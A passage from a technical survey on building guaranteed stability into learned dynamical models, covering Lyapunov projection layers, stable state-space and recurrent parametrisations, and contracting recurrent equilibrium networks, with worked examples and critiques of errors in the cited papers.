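Take $V(x) = \|x\|^2$, $\alpha = 1$, the state $x = (1, 0)$ and the proposal $\hat f = (0.5, 1)$. Then $V = 1$ and $\nabla V = (2, 0)$, so $\nabla V^{\top}\hat f + \alpha V = 1 + 1 = 2$. Dividing this by $\|\nabla V\|^2 = 4$ and multiplying by $\nabla V$ gives a correction of $(1, 0)$. Subtracting it from the proposal gives the velocity $(-0.5, 1)$, so the layer reverses the outward motion and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. The condition now holds with equality, since $(2,0)\cdot(-0.5, 1) = -1 = -\alpha V$.

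Training updates both networks to minimise the error of the corrected velocity, so $V$ can take a shape under which the recorded velocities need little correction. Training isn't guaranteed to find the best such shape, because the joint problem isn't convex. Even for a linear system $\dot x = Ax$ with $V = x^{\top}Qx$, the constraint contains products of $A$ and $Q$. *Learning interpretable and stable dynamical models via mixed-integer Lyapunov-constrained optimization* (2026) also learns under a Lyapunov constraint but avoids neural networks, describing them as black boxes that take a lot of computation to verify. Instead, it solves an optimisation problem in which some unknowns are whole numbers.

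### The shape of V

Suppose $V$ had a second minimum at a point $p$ away from the equilibrium. The gradient there is zero and $V(p)$ is positive, so the condition becomes $0 \le -\alpha V(p)$. No velocity satisfies that, and the layer divides by zero. $V$ must therefore have no stationary point except the equilibrium.

Manek and Kolter get this from an input-convex network, whose output is a convex function of its input. Its layers are

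$$z_1 = \sigma_0(W_0x + b_0), \qquad z_{i+1} = \sigma_i(U_i z_i + W_i x + b_i),$$

with no negative entries in $U_i$ and with activations $\sigma_i$ that are convex and never decrease. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, and so does applying such an activation, so convexity passes from each layer to the next. The weights $W_i$ can have either sign because they multiply the input directly, and a linear function is convex whatever its slope.

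The output $g(x)$ may have its minimum anywhere. To put the minimum of $V$ at the origin, Manek and Kolter use

$$V(x) = \sigma\big(g(x) - g(0)\big) + \epsilon\|x\|^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is a smoothed ReLU: zero for negative inputs, quadratic up to a small value $d$, and linear beyond. The first term is zero at the origin and never negative, even where $g$ is lower than $g(0)$. The second makes $V$ positive everywhere else and strictly convex, which leaves a single stationary point.

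### What the proof covers

The layer makes $V$ decay at the rate $\alpha$, so the proof of exponential stability only has to place $V$ between two multiples of $\|x\|^2$. $V$ is at least $\epsilon\|x\|^2$ by construction, and at most $M\|x\|^2$ for some $M$, because $\sigma$ is quadratic near zero and grows only linearly after that. Combining the bounds gives

$$\|x(t)\| \le \sqrt{M/\epsilon}\;\|x(0)\|\,e^{-\alpha t/2}.$$

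The paper gives the constant as $M/\epsilon$, without the square root, which is a looser but still valid bound. When $\epsilon$ is small, the constant is large, so a trajectory can move far from the equilibrium before returning.

The theorem allows any $\hat f$ with bounded weights, but this requirement is too weak at the equilibrium, where the correction is $0/0$. In one dimension, let $V = x^2$, $\alpha = 1$, and let the proposal be the constant velocity 1. The corrected velocity is $-x/2$ to the right of the origin. The proposal already satisfies the condition between $-2$ and 0, so the velocity there stays at 1. A state coming from the left therefore reaches the equilibrium at velocity 1, and its next move depends on what the software returns for $0/0$. If the proposal is $x$ instead of 1, the corrected velocity is $-x/2$ on both sides and doesn't jump at the origin.

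Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, point out that the factor $\nabla V/\|\nabla V\|^2$ diverges near the equilibrium, and conclude that layers built on it produce dynamics that are not locally Lipschitz. Local Lipschitz continuity normally guarantees that a differential equation has one solution from each starting state. The example with proposal $x$ shows that their conclusion is not always true, because a proposal that shrinks towards the equilibrium can offset the growing factor. Their own layer relies on the same effect, since it requires a proposal that is zero at the origin and shrinks there at least as fast as $\nabla V$. The first condition is easy to meet by training a network $h$ and using $h(x) - h(0)$ as the proposal.

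Another gap concerns an option that Manek and Kolter offer because a convex $V$ may fit the data badly. They pass the input through an invertible function $F$ first:

$$V(x) = \sigma\big(g(F(x)) - g(F(0))\big) + \epsilon\|x\|^2.$$

Invertibility keeps new minima out of $g(F(x))$. But the quadratic term stays outside the warp, and the sum can have a minimum that neither term has. Take $F(x_1, x_2) = (x_1,\ x_2 - 4\sin x_1)$, $g(y) = 0.1y_1^2 + 10y_2^2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. Where $\sigma$ is linear, $V$ equals, up to a constant,

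$$0.1x_1^2 + 10(x_2 - 4\sin x_1)^2 + 0.1(x_1^2 + x_2^2).$$

The first two terms form a narrow valley along the curve $x_2 = 4\sin x_1$, with a floor that slopes down to the origin. From $x_1 = \pi$ toward the origin, the valley first bends out to $x_2 = 4$, and the last term makes its floor rise toward that point. $V$ therefore has a second minimum near $(2.76, 1.49)$, so the theorem fails for this warp. An input-convex network can approximate this $g$ closely enough to keep the extra minimum.

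A more recent construction avoids the problem by defining all of $V$ in warped coordinates. *Learning Stable and Passive Neural Differential Equations* (2024) uses a bi-Lipschitz network $g$ whose output is now a vector. The network stretches every distance by a factor between $\mu > 0$ and $\nu$. Harting and colleagues use a network of this kind to set $V(x) = \tfrac12\|g(x) - g(0)\|^2$. This function satisfies $\|\nabla V\|^2 \ge 2\mu^2 V$, so its gradient can be zero only where $V$ is zero, but its level sets don't have to be convex.

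The guarantee also applies to continuous time, while a computer takes steps. Consider

$$f(x) = -\tfrac12 x + \omega Jx,$$

where $J$ turns a vector by 90 degrees. With $V = \|x\|^2$ and $\alpha = 1$ it satisfies the condition for every rotation speed $\omega$. The simplest integrator, $x + hf(x)$, multiplies $V$ at each step by $1 - h + (\tfrac14 + \omega^2)h^2$, which is below one only if $h < 1/(\tfrac14 + \omega^2)$. The limit is 0.8 for $\omega = 1$ and about 0.01 for $\omega = 10$. The worked projection is the case $\omega = 1$. A full step of 1 from $(1, 0)$ lands on $(0.5, 1)$, where $V$ has risen to 1.25. Since the layer puts no limit on sideways velocity, no step size is safe for all models of this kind, though a solver can compute $V$ after each step and retry with a shorter one if it rose.

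### Pendulums and video textures

Manek and Kolter first tested the model on damped pendulums with up to eight rigid links, each adding an angle and an angular velocity to the state. They trained on pairs of states and exact velocities from a simulator. With eight links, the errors of the stable model and an ordinary network both rose at the start of a 1,000-step rollout. The stable model's error then fell towards the end, while the ordinary network's kept rising.

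The paper attributes the late improvement to the pendulum's contraction, "implied by conservation of energy". The contraction is actually caused by damping, since a pendulum that conserved its energy would never settle. The fall in error is also partly guaranteed, because if the real system and the model both come to rest at the same known point, the gap between them has to close, however poor the earlier predictions were. The middle of the rollout is the harder test, and the stable model's errors grew there too.

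The second experiment used the stable model to generate video textures, which are clips of continuing motion, by predicting a latent state of 320 numbers. When an unconstrained network replaced the stable model, the latent state soon diverged and the picture froze. Judging by the paper's samples, the stable model kept producing realistic frames over long rollouts, but the paper gives no numerical score.

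The theorem fits this experiment poorly. Exponential stability takes every trajectory to the latent origin, so each video must eventually fade into one still image, and a long run of moving frames shows only that convergence was slow. The paper also writes the training loss as if $f(z_t)$ were the next latent state, but the theorem and the numerical integration that produced the videos treat $f$ as a velocity. With $V = \|z\|^2$, the layer forces $z^{\top}f(z) \le -\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|z\|^2$. This is reasonable for a velocity, which then points back towards the origin, but a next state that satisfies the inequality lies on the opposite side of the origin from the current one.

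### Predicting the next state directly

A model that outputs the next state needs no integrator, and its guarantee can refer to the steps that the computer takes. Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics*, require $V(x_{t+1}) \le \beta V(x_t)$ for a fixed $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If the proposed state $\hat f(x_t)$ violates this, they shrink it towards the origin by the factor

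$$\gamma = \frac{\beta V(x_t)}{V(\hat f(x_t))}.$$

For a convex $V$ with $V(0) = 0$, shrinking a vector by a factor $\gamma$ shrinks $V$ by at least as much, so $V(\gamma \hat f(x_t)) \le \gamma V(\hat f(x_t)) = \beta V(x_t)$. The problem at the equilibrium also disappears, because the bound on $V(x_{t+1})$ approaches zero as $x_t$ does, which forces the next state to zero whatever the network outputs.

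The formula often shrinks the proposed state more than the condition requires. For example, let $V = \|x\|^2$, $\beta = 0.81$ and $x_t = (1, 0)$, and let the proposed next state be $(1.2, 0.9)$. $V$ at the proposal is 2.25, so $\gamma = 0.36$ and the next state is $(0.432, 0.324)$, where $V$ is about 0.29. The condition only requires $V$ to be at most 0.81, which a factor of 0.6 would have met exactly, at $(0.72, 0.54)$.

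Lawrence and colleagues find that exact factor numerically, which also removes the need for convexity. They solve $V(\gamma\hat f(x_t)) = \beta V(x_t)$ for $\gamma$. The left side is too small at $\gamma = 0$ and too large at $\gamma = 1$, so a solution lies between, and repeatedly halving the interval is certain to find one. The solver mainly uses Newton's method, which is usually faster, and falls back on halving when a Newton step leaves the interval. Training differentiates the solution with respect to the weights without having to store the solver's steps.

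Their proof assumes that $V$ strictly increases along every straight line out from the origin. Its level sets can then have dents, but each such line crosses a level set at most once. Without this assumption, there could be several solutions, and $\gamma$ could jump between them. The model also remains stable only if the solver's tolerance is small enough. A tolerance below $(1-\beta)V(x_t)$ is sufficient, but that threshold falls to zero as the state settles, so any fixed tolerance eventually becomes too large.

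In one test, they trained three versions on a two-dimensional system whose textbook Lyapunov function is not quadratic, sampled every 0.1 time units. Both versions with a convex $V$ strayed from the true trajectory in the example shown, and the version with the numerical solver followed it more closely. *LILAD* (2025) applies the same kind of shrinking to systems the model was not trained on. Its dynamics model and its $V$ both take an extra input, a prompt of recorded state pairs from the new system. When a prediction violates the Lyapunov condition at test time, *LILAD* multiplies the prediction by a factor between 0 and 1.

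### Models with random transitions

Real measurements are noisy, so Lawrence and colleagues also built a model that predicts a probability distribution for the next state. A network outputs the means, variances and weights of several Gaussian distributions, and the model draws the next state from their mixture. A natural goal is almost sure stability, which here includes convergence to the equilibrium with probability one. Testing the expected value of $V$ directly is intractable for a general $V$, so Lawrence and colleagues constrain the mean and the spread of the distribution separately.

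The scaling step makes each predicted mean $\mu_{t+1}$ satisfy $V(\mu_{t+1}) \le \beta V(\mu_t)$. The method then rescales the network's variances so that the spread vanishes in proportion to $V(\mu_{t+1})$. Despite the paper's title, its main theorem proves only mean-square stability, meaning that the expected squared distance from the equilibrium stays small if the starting state is close enough. The same conditions also imply convergence to zero with probability one, because they bound the expected squared distance by a constant times $\beta^t$, which has a finite sum over all steps.

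That argument needs each mean to be compared with the previous mean. In training on isolated pairs of states, the previous mean is unknown, and Lawrence and colleagues use the observed state $x_t$ instead. They warn that this substitute need not keep whole rollouts stable. A simple case is

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t\,(1 + 0.5\,\xi_t),$$

with $\xi_t$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The mean satisfies $V(\mu_{t+1}) \le 0.81\,V(x_t)$ for $V = x^2$, and the noise shrinks with the mean. Yet the expected square grows by a factor of $0.81 \times 1.25 = 1.0125$ every step, because rare paths become enormous, even though almost every path goes to zero.

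All of this requires noise that vanishes at the equilibrium, which excludes a thermostat or a robot joint that keeps jittering around its resting point. Lawrence and colleagues tested the model on a two-dimensional stochastic differential equation that meets this requirement, scoring it on 20 trajectories from new starting states. They present its advantage over an unconstrained mixture model as evidence for building stability into the model.

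### Settling on a cycle or a line

Many systems settle into a repeating motion, or onto a continuum of resting points. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets*, generalise the projection layer to such cases. The user chooses a simple set $\tilde S$, such as a circle, in a latent space, and a learned invertible function $\phi$ deforms it into the shape the data need. With $P z$ the point of $\tilde S$ nearest to $z$, their function is

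$$V(z) = \sigma\big(q(z) - q(Pz)\big) + \epsilon\|z - Pz\|^2,$$

where $q$ is an input-convex network. $V$ is zero on the whole set. A projection outside the set makes $V$ fall, and another on the set removes any velocity that would carry the state off it.

The proof assumes that $\tilde S$ is convex, which is true of a disc but not of a circle. Global convergence to a cycle in the plane is impossible, because every closed orbit there surrounds an equilibrium, and a state that starts at that equilibrium never reaches the orbit.

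The paper makes an error in the last step of the construction, where it converts the latent velocity back with $f(x) = \phi^{-1}(\tilde f(\phi(x)))$. This treats a velocity as a position. By the chain rule, the correct conversion is $\dot x = J_\phi(x)^{-1}\tilde f(\phi(x))$, where $J_\phi$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\phi$. For example, with $\phi(x) = x + 1$ and the latent dynamics $\dot z = -z$, the state should settle at $x = -1$, but the printed formula gives $\dot x = -x - 2$, which settles at $-2$. The guarantee as printed therefore holds when $\phi$ is the identity but not for a general learned $\phi$.

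Takeishi and Kawahara used the identity in their two simplest tests. In the first, on a system that approaches the unit circle, the model trained on four sequences of 20 steps and had lower long-run errors than an unconstrained network. The second system was $\dot x_1 = x_1(1 - x_2)$, $\dot x_2 = x_1^2$, which they describe as having stable resting points all along the line $x_1 = 0$. But $x_1^2 + (x_2 - 1)^2$ is constant along its trajectories, so a state that starts near the line with $x_2 < 1$ moves away in a half-circle and returns to the line where $x_2 > 1$. The resting points below $x_2 = 1$ are therefore unstable, and the imposed property is false there.

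The most striking result came from fluid flowing past a cylinder, where vortices grow slowly and then peel off in a steady rhythm. Takeishi and Kawahara compressed each snapshot from 89,351 numbers to 26 and trained only on the period before the rhythm was established. When used to continue the developed flow, both an unconstrained model and one with a stable equilibrium failed to reproduce the oscillation, while the model with a built-in cycle reproduced it with a slight error in timing. The researchers specified that a cycle exists, and the model learned its form. This test used a learned $\phi$, so if the code follows the printed formula, the theorem doesn't support the result, which is instead evidence of a useful bias in the model. Each pass over the training data took about 100 milliseconds, compared with 30 for the unconstrained model.

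### Stability with a boundary

Until recently, most of this work enforced convergence from every starting state. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) still presents Manek and Kolter's construction with a convex $V$, along with an alternative that uses a constrained matrix-valued network to get asymptotic stability. However, many real equilibria attract only nearby states. For example, a power grid recovers from a small disturbance but loses synchrony after a large one.

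Harting and colleagues show why the older layer does badly there. Trajectories of the real system run along the edge of the region of attraction, so a $V$ whose level set matches the edge doesn't change along them. The layer demands that $V$ fall at the rate $\alpha V$ all the same, and so it adds an error of about $\alpha V/\|\nabla V\|$ to a good proposal. Their own layer discards the part of the proposal along $\nabla V$ everywhere and replaces it. With $v = \nabla V/\|\nabla V\|$ and a learned function $\omega$ that is positive away from the origin,

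$$f = \hat f - v\,v^{\top}\hat f - v\,\omega\,(1 - V^2), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \dot V = -\|\nabla V\|\,\omega\,(1 - V^2).$$

$V$ falls where it is below 1, stays constant where it equals 1 and rises where it is above 1. The learned model's region of attraction is therefore exactly the set where $V < 1$. In one dimension, $V = x^2$ and $\omega = |x|$ give $\dot x = -x(1 - x^4)$, which converges to zero from any starting point between $-1$ and 1 and diverges from any starting point outside that range.

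They also prove that, if its three networks are flexible enough, the construction can approximate any sufficiently smooth system with an exponentially stable equilibrium, on bounded parts of the equilibrium's region of attraction. They can show that the network they use for $\hat f$ is flexible enough, but the question is open for the networks they use for $V$ and $\omega$.

The three test systems, all two-dimensional, were two versions of the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time and a model of two connected power generators. The learned boundary classified between 96.5% and 98.8% of test states correctly. A classical method that fits a polynomial Lyapunov function to the known equations classified 64.8% to 93.3% correctly, but it never made the unsafe error of counting an escaping state as a returning one. The learned boundary made that error in two of the three systems. For the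 generators, 3.3% of the states it placed inside the region were outside. The region is exact only for the learned model, and the real system's region can differ.

On the oscillators, predictions inside the region improved. In the harder version, the median relative error was 0.078, compared with 0.653 for Manek and Kolter's model, but the means were close, at 0.524 and 0.571, because predictions for some trajectories were badly wrong. On the generators, Manek and Kolter's model was more accurate, with a median of 0.002 compared with 0.014. Harting and colleagues explain that a small change to the equations makes that system globally stable, so forcing global convergence reduced the accuracy of Manek and Kolter's model only slightly and left it with an easier fitting problem.

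## How can recurrent and state-space models be made stable for every setting of their weights?

The projection layers of the last section evaluate a Lyapunov function at each step and correct the prediction. Recurrent networks and state-space models can avoid this extra computation. Designers write the weights as functions of free parameters so that the model is stable whatever values those parameters take. Even linear models need some guarantee of this kind because, as *Learning Stable Koopman Embeddings for Identification and Control* (2024) points out, a model fitted to a stable system can be unstable. If the true state shrinks by a factor of 0.99 per step and noise pushes the fitted factor to 1.01, the one-step error is tiny, but after 1,000 steps the model has multiplied its starting state by about 21,000.

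### Linear recurrences

A linear state-space model updates its state by $x(t+1) = \Lambda x(t) + Bu(t)$. *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024) notes that any square matrix becomes diagonalisable after an arbitrarily small change to its entries. Designers can therefore take $\Lambda$ to be diagonal with complex entries and lose almost nothing. Each diagonal entry $\lambda$ multiplies one component of the state. If $|\lambda| < 1$, the component decays, and if $\lambda$ is not real, it also rotates, which lets the model oscillate.

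The Linear Recurrent Unit, introduced in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023), has entries of the form

$$\lambda = \exp(-\exp(a) + ib).$$

The factor $\exp(ib)$ has modulus one, so $|\lambda| = \exp(-\exp(a))$. Since $\exp(a)$ is positive for every real $a$, $|\lambda|$ always lies strictly between 0 and 1, and gradient descent can move $a$ and $b$ anywhere without making the recurrence unstable. For example, $|\lambda|$ is about 0.37 at $a = 0$ and 0.99 at $a = -4.6$.

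This form helped on most tasks in the Long Range Arena, a benchmark with long input sequences. A long memory needs $|\lambda|$ close to one, where an unconstrained entry easily becomes unstable during training. Enforcing stability allowed initial moduli of up to 0.99, which improved performance. *Linear Recurrent Unit with Semantic Modulation for Image Super-Resolution* (2026) still uses this form.

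The state of a stable component can still grow large. With $\lambda = 0.99$, a constant input of 1 drives the state to 100. *Online learning of long-range dependencies* (2023) describes the usual remedy, which is to multiply the input by a learned factor that starts at $\sqrt{1 - |\lambda|^2}$, or 0.14 here. This initial factor gives the state unit variance when the inputs are independent random numbers of unit variance, but a constant input of 1 still drives the state to 14. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding also makes the computed modulus exactly one once $a$ falls below about $-17$, so the state no longer decays.

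The guarantee also assumes that the inputs don't depend on the model's own outputs. The recurrence $h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + u(t)$ is stable, but if its output $h$ is fed back as the input $u$, it becomes $h(t+1) = 1.5h(t)$, which is unstable. A sequence model that takes its own predictions as input contains such a loop, which the constraint on $\lambda$ doesn't cover. A world model that carries its state internally and takes only a given sequence of actions as input has no such loop. Nonlinear layers between the recurrences don't affect the guarantee either, because they lie outside each recurrence's own loop.

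The alternative is to repair the matrix after fitting. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Spectral Clipping* fits a linear model by ordinary least squares, then reduces every eigenvalue of modulus above one to modulus one and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. This is simple, and the paper reports accurate predictions on benchmarks. But components of the state with eigenvalues of modulus one don't decay, so a constant input can make the state grow without limit, as in $x(t+1) = x(t) + 1$.

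### A generator that makes the norm fall

A second construction works on full matrices. Let the state evolve by $\dot z = Gz$ with

$$G = -S + A,$$

where $S$ is symmetric and positive definite, and $A$ is skew-symmetric, meaning $A^{\top} = -A$. Then $z^{\top}Az = 0$ for every $z$, because this number equals its own negative. So

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|z\|^2 = 2z^{\top}Gz = -2z^{\top}Sz \le -2s\|z\|^2,$$

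where $s > 0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $S$. The matrix $A$ only rotates the state and $S$ shrinks it. Over one unit of time the exact update is $z(t+1) = e^{G}z(t)$, which reduces the length of every vector by at least the factor $e^{-s}$. Free matrices $L$ and $R$ give suitable parameters through $S = LL^{\top} + \epsilon I$ and $A = R - R^{\top}$. The Linear Recurrent Unit's formula is the special case in which $\exp(a)$ is the shrinkage and $b$ the rotation of a single complex component.

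Some stable matrices don't have this form. The generator with rows $(-1, 10)$ and $(0, -1)$ has both eigenvalues at $-1$, but it lengthens some vectors before they decay. Measuring the second coordinate in units ten times smaller replaces the 10 with 1, and the rescaled matrix does have the form. In a latent model the encoder can learn such a rescaling, so the restriction limits the model less than it seems to.

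*Provably Stable Neural Dynamics via Koopman Operator Certificates* (Dadwal, 2026) builds a latent world model on this generator. A Koopman model encodes the state of a nonlinear system into a vector that then evolves linearly, and here $\|z\|^2$ is guaranteed to be a Lyapunov function for the latent dynamics, with no check needed after training. Dadwal also proves that the model is practically input-to-state stable in the original state space if the encoder and decoder are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that each stretches distances by factors between two positive constants. "Practically" means that the bound includes a fixed remainder that need not vanish when the disturbance does. The condition on the decoder carries the latent decay over to the predictions. Without disturbances, if the decoder $D$ stretches distances by at most $L_D$, then $\|D(z(t)) - D(0)\| \le L_D e^{-st}\|z(0)\|$, so the prediction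 settles at $D(0)$.

This also limits what the model can represent. With a one-to-one encoder, the model, like any globally stable model, cannot represent a system with two equilibria. Dadwal proves a theorem on when a strictly stable representation cannot be exact. In the experiments, the model stayed bounded on four benchmarks where unconstrained models diverged, including the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system that never settles. Without an input, a rollout of the stable model must converge to the single point $D(0)$, so on the Lorenz attractor it stays bounded but has the wrong long-run behaviour.

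*∂CBDs* (2026) bounds the norm differently. It writes the latent transition as $K = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, with $U$ and $V$ orthogonal, and passes the stretching factors in $\Sigma$ through a sigmoid to keep them below one. Its example is the Van der Pol oscillator, which in its usual form settles into a repeating cycle. A latent state that shrinks to zero can follow that cycle only for a while.

### When the input changes the transition

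Many current sequence models choose the transition matrix anew at each step, as a function of the input. For one fixed matrix, a spectral radius below one suffices: as *Sessa* (2026) uses in a proof, the powers of the matrix then shrink geometrically, up to a constant. For a changing matrix it doesn't, as the alternating pair $A_a$ and $A_b$ showed in the first section. A more extreme pair is

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad M^{\top} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 10 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

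Both matrices again have spectral radius 0.5. An input that makes the model alternate between them takes the state from $(0, 1)$ to $(10, 0.5)$ and then to $(5, 100.25)$. The largest eigenvalue of $M^{\top}M$ is about 100.5, so the state grows by that factor every two steps.

The right quantity is the joint spectral radius, the fastest growth per step that any ordering of the matrices can produce. For $M$ and $M^{\top}$, it is about 10. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) defines stability for input-dependent linear systems as a joint spectral radius below one. For a bounded set of matrices, this condition holds exactly when, in some single norm, every matrix shrinks every vector by at least some fixed factor.

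A single quadratic function of the state that serves for all inputs can be hard to find, and none exists for $M$ and $M^{\top}$. *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (2025) studies such a function and gives sufficient conditions for input-to-state stability. Searching for one means solving a matrix inequality over every possible input. According to *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025), this takes a lot of computation and may have no solution.

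Designers usually avoid the search for a shared norm by choosing matrices that never lengthen a vector in the ordinary Euclidean norm. In a selective state-space model, as used in some language models, the transition matrix is diagonal with entries $e^{\Delta a_n}$, where the input sets the step size $\Delta > 0$ and each $a_n$ is negative. *MIRA* (2026) notes that every entry therefore lies between 0 and 1, so no sequence of inputs can make the product of these matrices lengthen a vector. The rate of decay varies with the input, and an input that drives $\Delta$ towards zero leaves the memory almost unchanged. The state remains bounded if the inputs and $\Delta$ are bounded, because the model also multiplies each new input by $\Delta$.

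A diagonal form restricts a model with varying transitions, unlike one with a fixed transition. *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* explains that one change of coordinates must diagonalise every transition at once. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) lists alternatives that keep the Euclidean norm, including damped complex rotations and orthogonal transitions. Orthogonal matrices preserve length exactly, so their products can't grow without bound, but errors in the state never fade.

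RWKV-7, a recurrent architecture for language modelling, shows how the gap can appear in practice. Its transition is

$$A_t = \mathrm{diag}(w_t) - \hat\kappa_t^{\top}(a_t \odot \hat\kappa_t),$$

where $\hat\kappa_t$ is a row vector of length one, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the entries of $w_t$ and $a_t$ lie between 0 and 1, with those of $w_t$ above about 0.545. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) proves that all eigenvalues of $A_t$ lie between $-1$ and 1. Its proof that products of the matrices stay bounded needs the further assumption that $a_t$ doesn't change over time. The reason is that $A_t$ becomes symmetric after a rescaling of the coordinates that depends on $a_t$, so a changing $a_t$ means a changing norm.

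A two-dimensional example shows that the extra assumption matters. Both entries of $w$ are 0.99, and the model alternates between $\hat\kappa = (0.5, 0.866)$ with $a = (0.99, 0.01)$ and $\hat\kappa = (0.866, 0.5)$ with $a = (0.01, 0.99)$. Each transition matrix has largest eigenvalue 0.99, but their product has an eigenvalue of about 1.20, so some states grow by about 20% every two steps. The eigenvalue condition allows this sequence, though a trained model may never produce it.

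### Contraction in nonlinear networks

The common norm carries over to nonlinear models. Let $J(x,u)$ be the Jacobian of $f$ with respect to the state. If there are a positive definite matrix $P$ and an $\alpha < 1$ with

$$J(x,u)^{\top} P\, J(x,u) \preceq \alpha^2 P \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } u,$$

then the model is contracting. (The sign $\preceq$ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalue.) To see why, draw the straight line between two states. The difference between their successors is the integral of $J$ along that line, applied to the original difference, and $J$ shrinks lengths by at least $\alpha$ in the norm $\sqrt{x^{\top}Px}$ at every point of it. In more general versions $P$ varies with the state.

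For the standard recurrent network $x(t+1) = \sigma(Wx(t) + Uu(t) + b)$, the Jacobian is $DW$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes. If the slopes lie between 0 and 1, as they do for ReLU and tanh, then $\|DW\| \le \|W\|$, so the network is contracting if the spectral norm of $W$ is below one.

The spectral radius is no substitute. The matrix

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ 1.5 & -1.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

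has both eigenvalues equal to zero. Without an activation, every state would reach the same equilibrium in two steps. With ReLU and the bias $(0, -10)$, the network has equilibria at both $(0, 0)$ and $(15, 5)$, so two trajectories can stay apart forever.

Spectral normalisation enforces the norm condition by dividing a free matrix by its spectral norm and multiplying the result by a number below one. Software often estimates the norm by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a test vector. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so after too few iterations the normalised matrix can have a norm slightly above the target.

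The norm condition is also stricter than necessary. The matrix $M$ above has norm 10, but multiplying the second coordinate by 100 reduces its off-diagonal entry from 10 to 0.1 and its norm to 0.55. The argument still holds when each coordinate is rescaled separately, because $D$ is diagonal, so a network with $W = M$ is contracting. A network that could switch between $M$ and $M^{\top}$ would need opposite rescalings for the two matrices.

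### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, search for the network and its norm together. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) is a linear system connected in a loop with a layer of activations:

$$\begin{aligned} x_{t+1} &= Ax_t + B_1w_t + B_2u_t + b_x, \\ v_t &= C_1x_t + D_{11}w_t + D_{12}u_t + b_v, \qquad w_t = \sigma(v_t), \\ y_t &= C_2x_t + D_{21}w_t + D_{22}u_t + b_y. \end{aligned}$$

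The vectors $v_t$ and $w_t$ hold the inputs and outputs of the neurons. Because $D_{11}$ feeds the outputs back to the inputs within the same time step, $w_t$ appears on both sides of

$$w_t = \sigma(D_{11}w_t + r_t),$$

where $r_t$ stands for the terms that come from the state, the input and the bias.

This is an implicit layer, whose output is the solution of an equation. Ordinary deep networks are a special case, since $D_{11}$ can feed the output of one group of neurons into the next.

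The equation needs exactly one solution. For a single ReLU neuron with $D_{11} = 2$ and $r_t = -1$, both $w = 0$ and $w = 1$ solve it, and with $r_t = 1$ nothing does. A sufficient condition is that some diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ with positive entries makes

$$\mathcal{W} = 2\Lambda - \Lambda D_{11} - D_{11}^{\top}\Lambda$$

positive definite. For one neuron this means $D_{11} < 1$, so strong negative feedback is allowed.

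The contraction condition asks for a positive definite $P$ and a $\Lambda$ of this kind such that

$$(Ap + B_1q)^{\top}P(Ap + B_1q) < p^{\top}Pp - 2q^{\top}\Lambda C_1p + q^{\top}\mathcal{W}q$$

for all vectors $p$ and $q$ that are not both zero. Written with matrices, it requires a symmetric matrix built from the weights, $P$ and $\Lambda$ to be positive definite. To derive contraction from it, run the model from two starting states with the same inputs and write $\Delta$ for the differences. An activation slope between 0 and 1 means that $\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i) \ge 0$ for each neuron, so the weighted sum $\Gamma = 2\Delta w^{\top}\Lambda(\Delta v - \Delta w)$ is never negative. Putting $p = \Delta x_t$ and $q = \Delta w_t$ into the condition gives

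$$V_{t+1} < V_t - \Gamma_t \le V_t, \qquad V_t = \Delta x_t^{\top}P\Delta x_t,$$

unless both differences are zero. (The paper's appendix prints $\Gamma$ with the wrong sign, which doesn't affect the result.) Since the inequality is strict and quadratic, $V$ falls by at least a fixed factor per step.

Checking this condition for given weights is a routine computation, but imposing it during training is awkward, because $P$ and $\Lambda$ multiply the weights. Revay and colleagues therefore work backwards from a matrix that satisfies it. They multiply the state equation by an invertible matrix $E$ and the neuron equation by $\Lambda$, which gives new weights $F = EA$, $\mathcal{B}_1 = EB_1$, $\mathcal{C}_1 = \Lambda C_1$ and $\mathcal{D}_{11} = \Lambda D_{11}$. The model is then contracting if

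$$H = \begin{bmatrix} E + E^{\top} - \mathcal{P} & F^{\top} & -\mathcal{C}_1^{\top} \\ F & \mathcal{P} & \mathcal{B}_1 \\ -\mathcal{C}_1 & \mathcal{B}_1^{\top} & \mathcal{W} \end{bmatrix} \succ 0,$$

where $\succ 0$ means positive definite and $P = E^{\top}\mathcal{P}^{-1}E$. Each weight in $H$ now appears on its own.

Any matrix of the form $X^{\top}X + \epsilon I$ is positive definite, whatever $X$ is. So the method sets $H = X^{\top}X + \epsilon I$ for a free $X$ and reads the weights off its blocks:

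$$F = H_{21}, \quad \mathcal{P} = H_{22}, \quad \mathcal{B}_1 = H_{23}, \quad \mathcal{C}_1 = -H_{31}, \quad E = \tfrac12(H_{11} + \mathcal{P} + Y - Y^{\top}),$$

where $Y$ is another free matrix. In the acyclic version, in which each neuron receives signals only from earlier ones, the diagonal of $H_{33}$ gives $2\Lambda$ and the part below the diagonal gives $-\mathcal{D}_{11}$. Dividing out $E$ and $\Lambda$ recovers the original weights. The matrices $B_2$, $C_2$, $D_{12}$, $D_{21}$, $D_{22}$ and the biases don't affect contraction and are free.

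With one state and one neuron we can follow the numbers. Take

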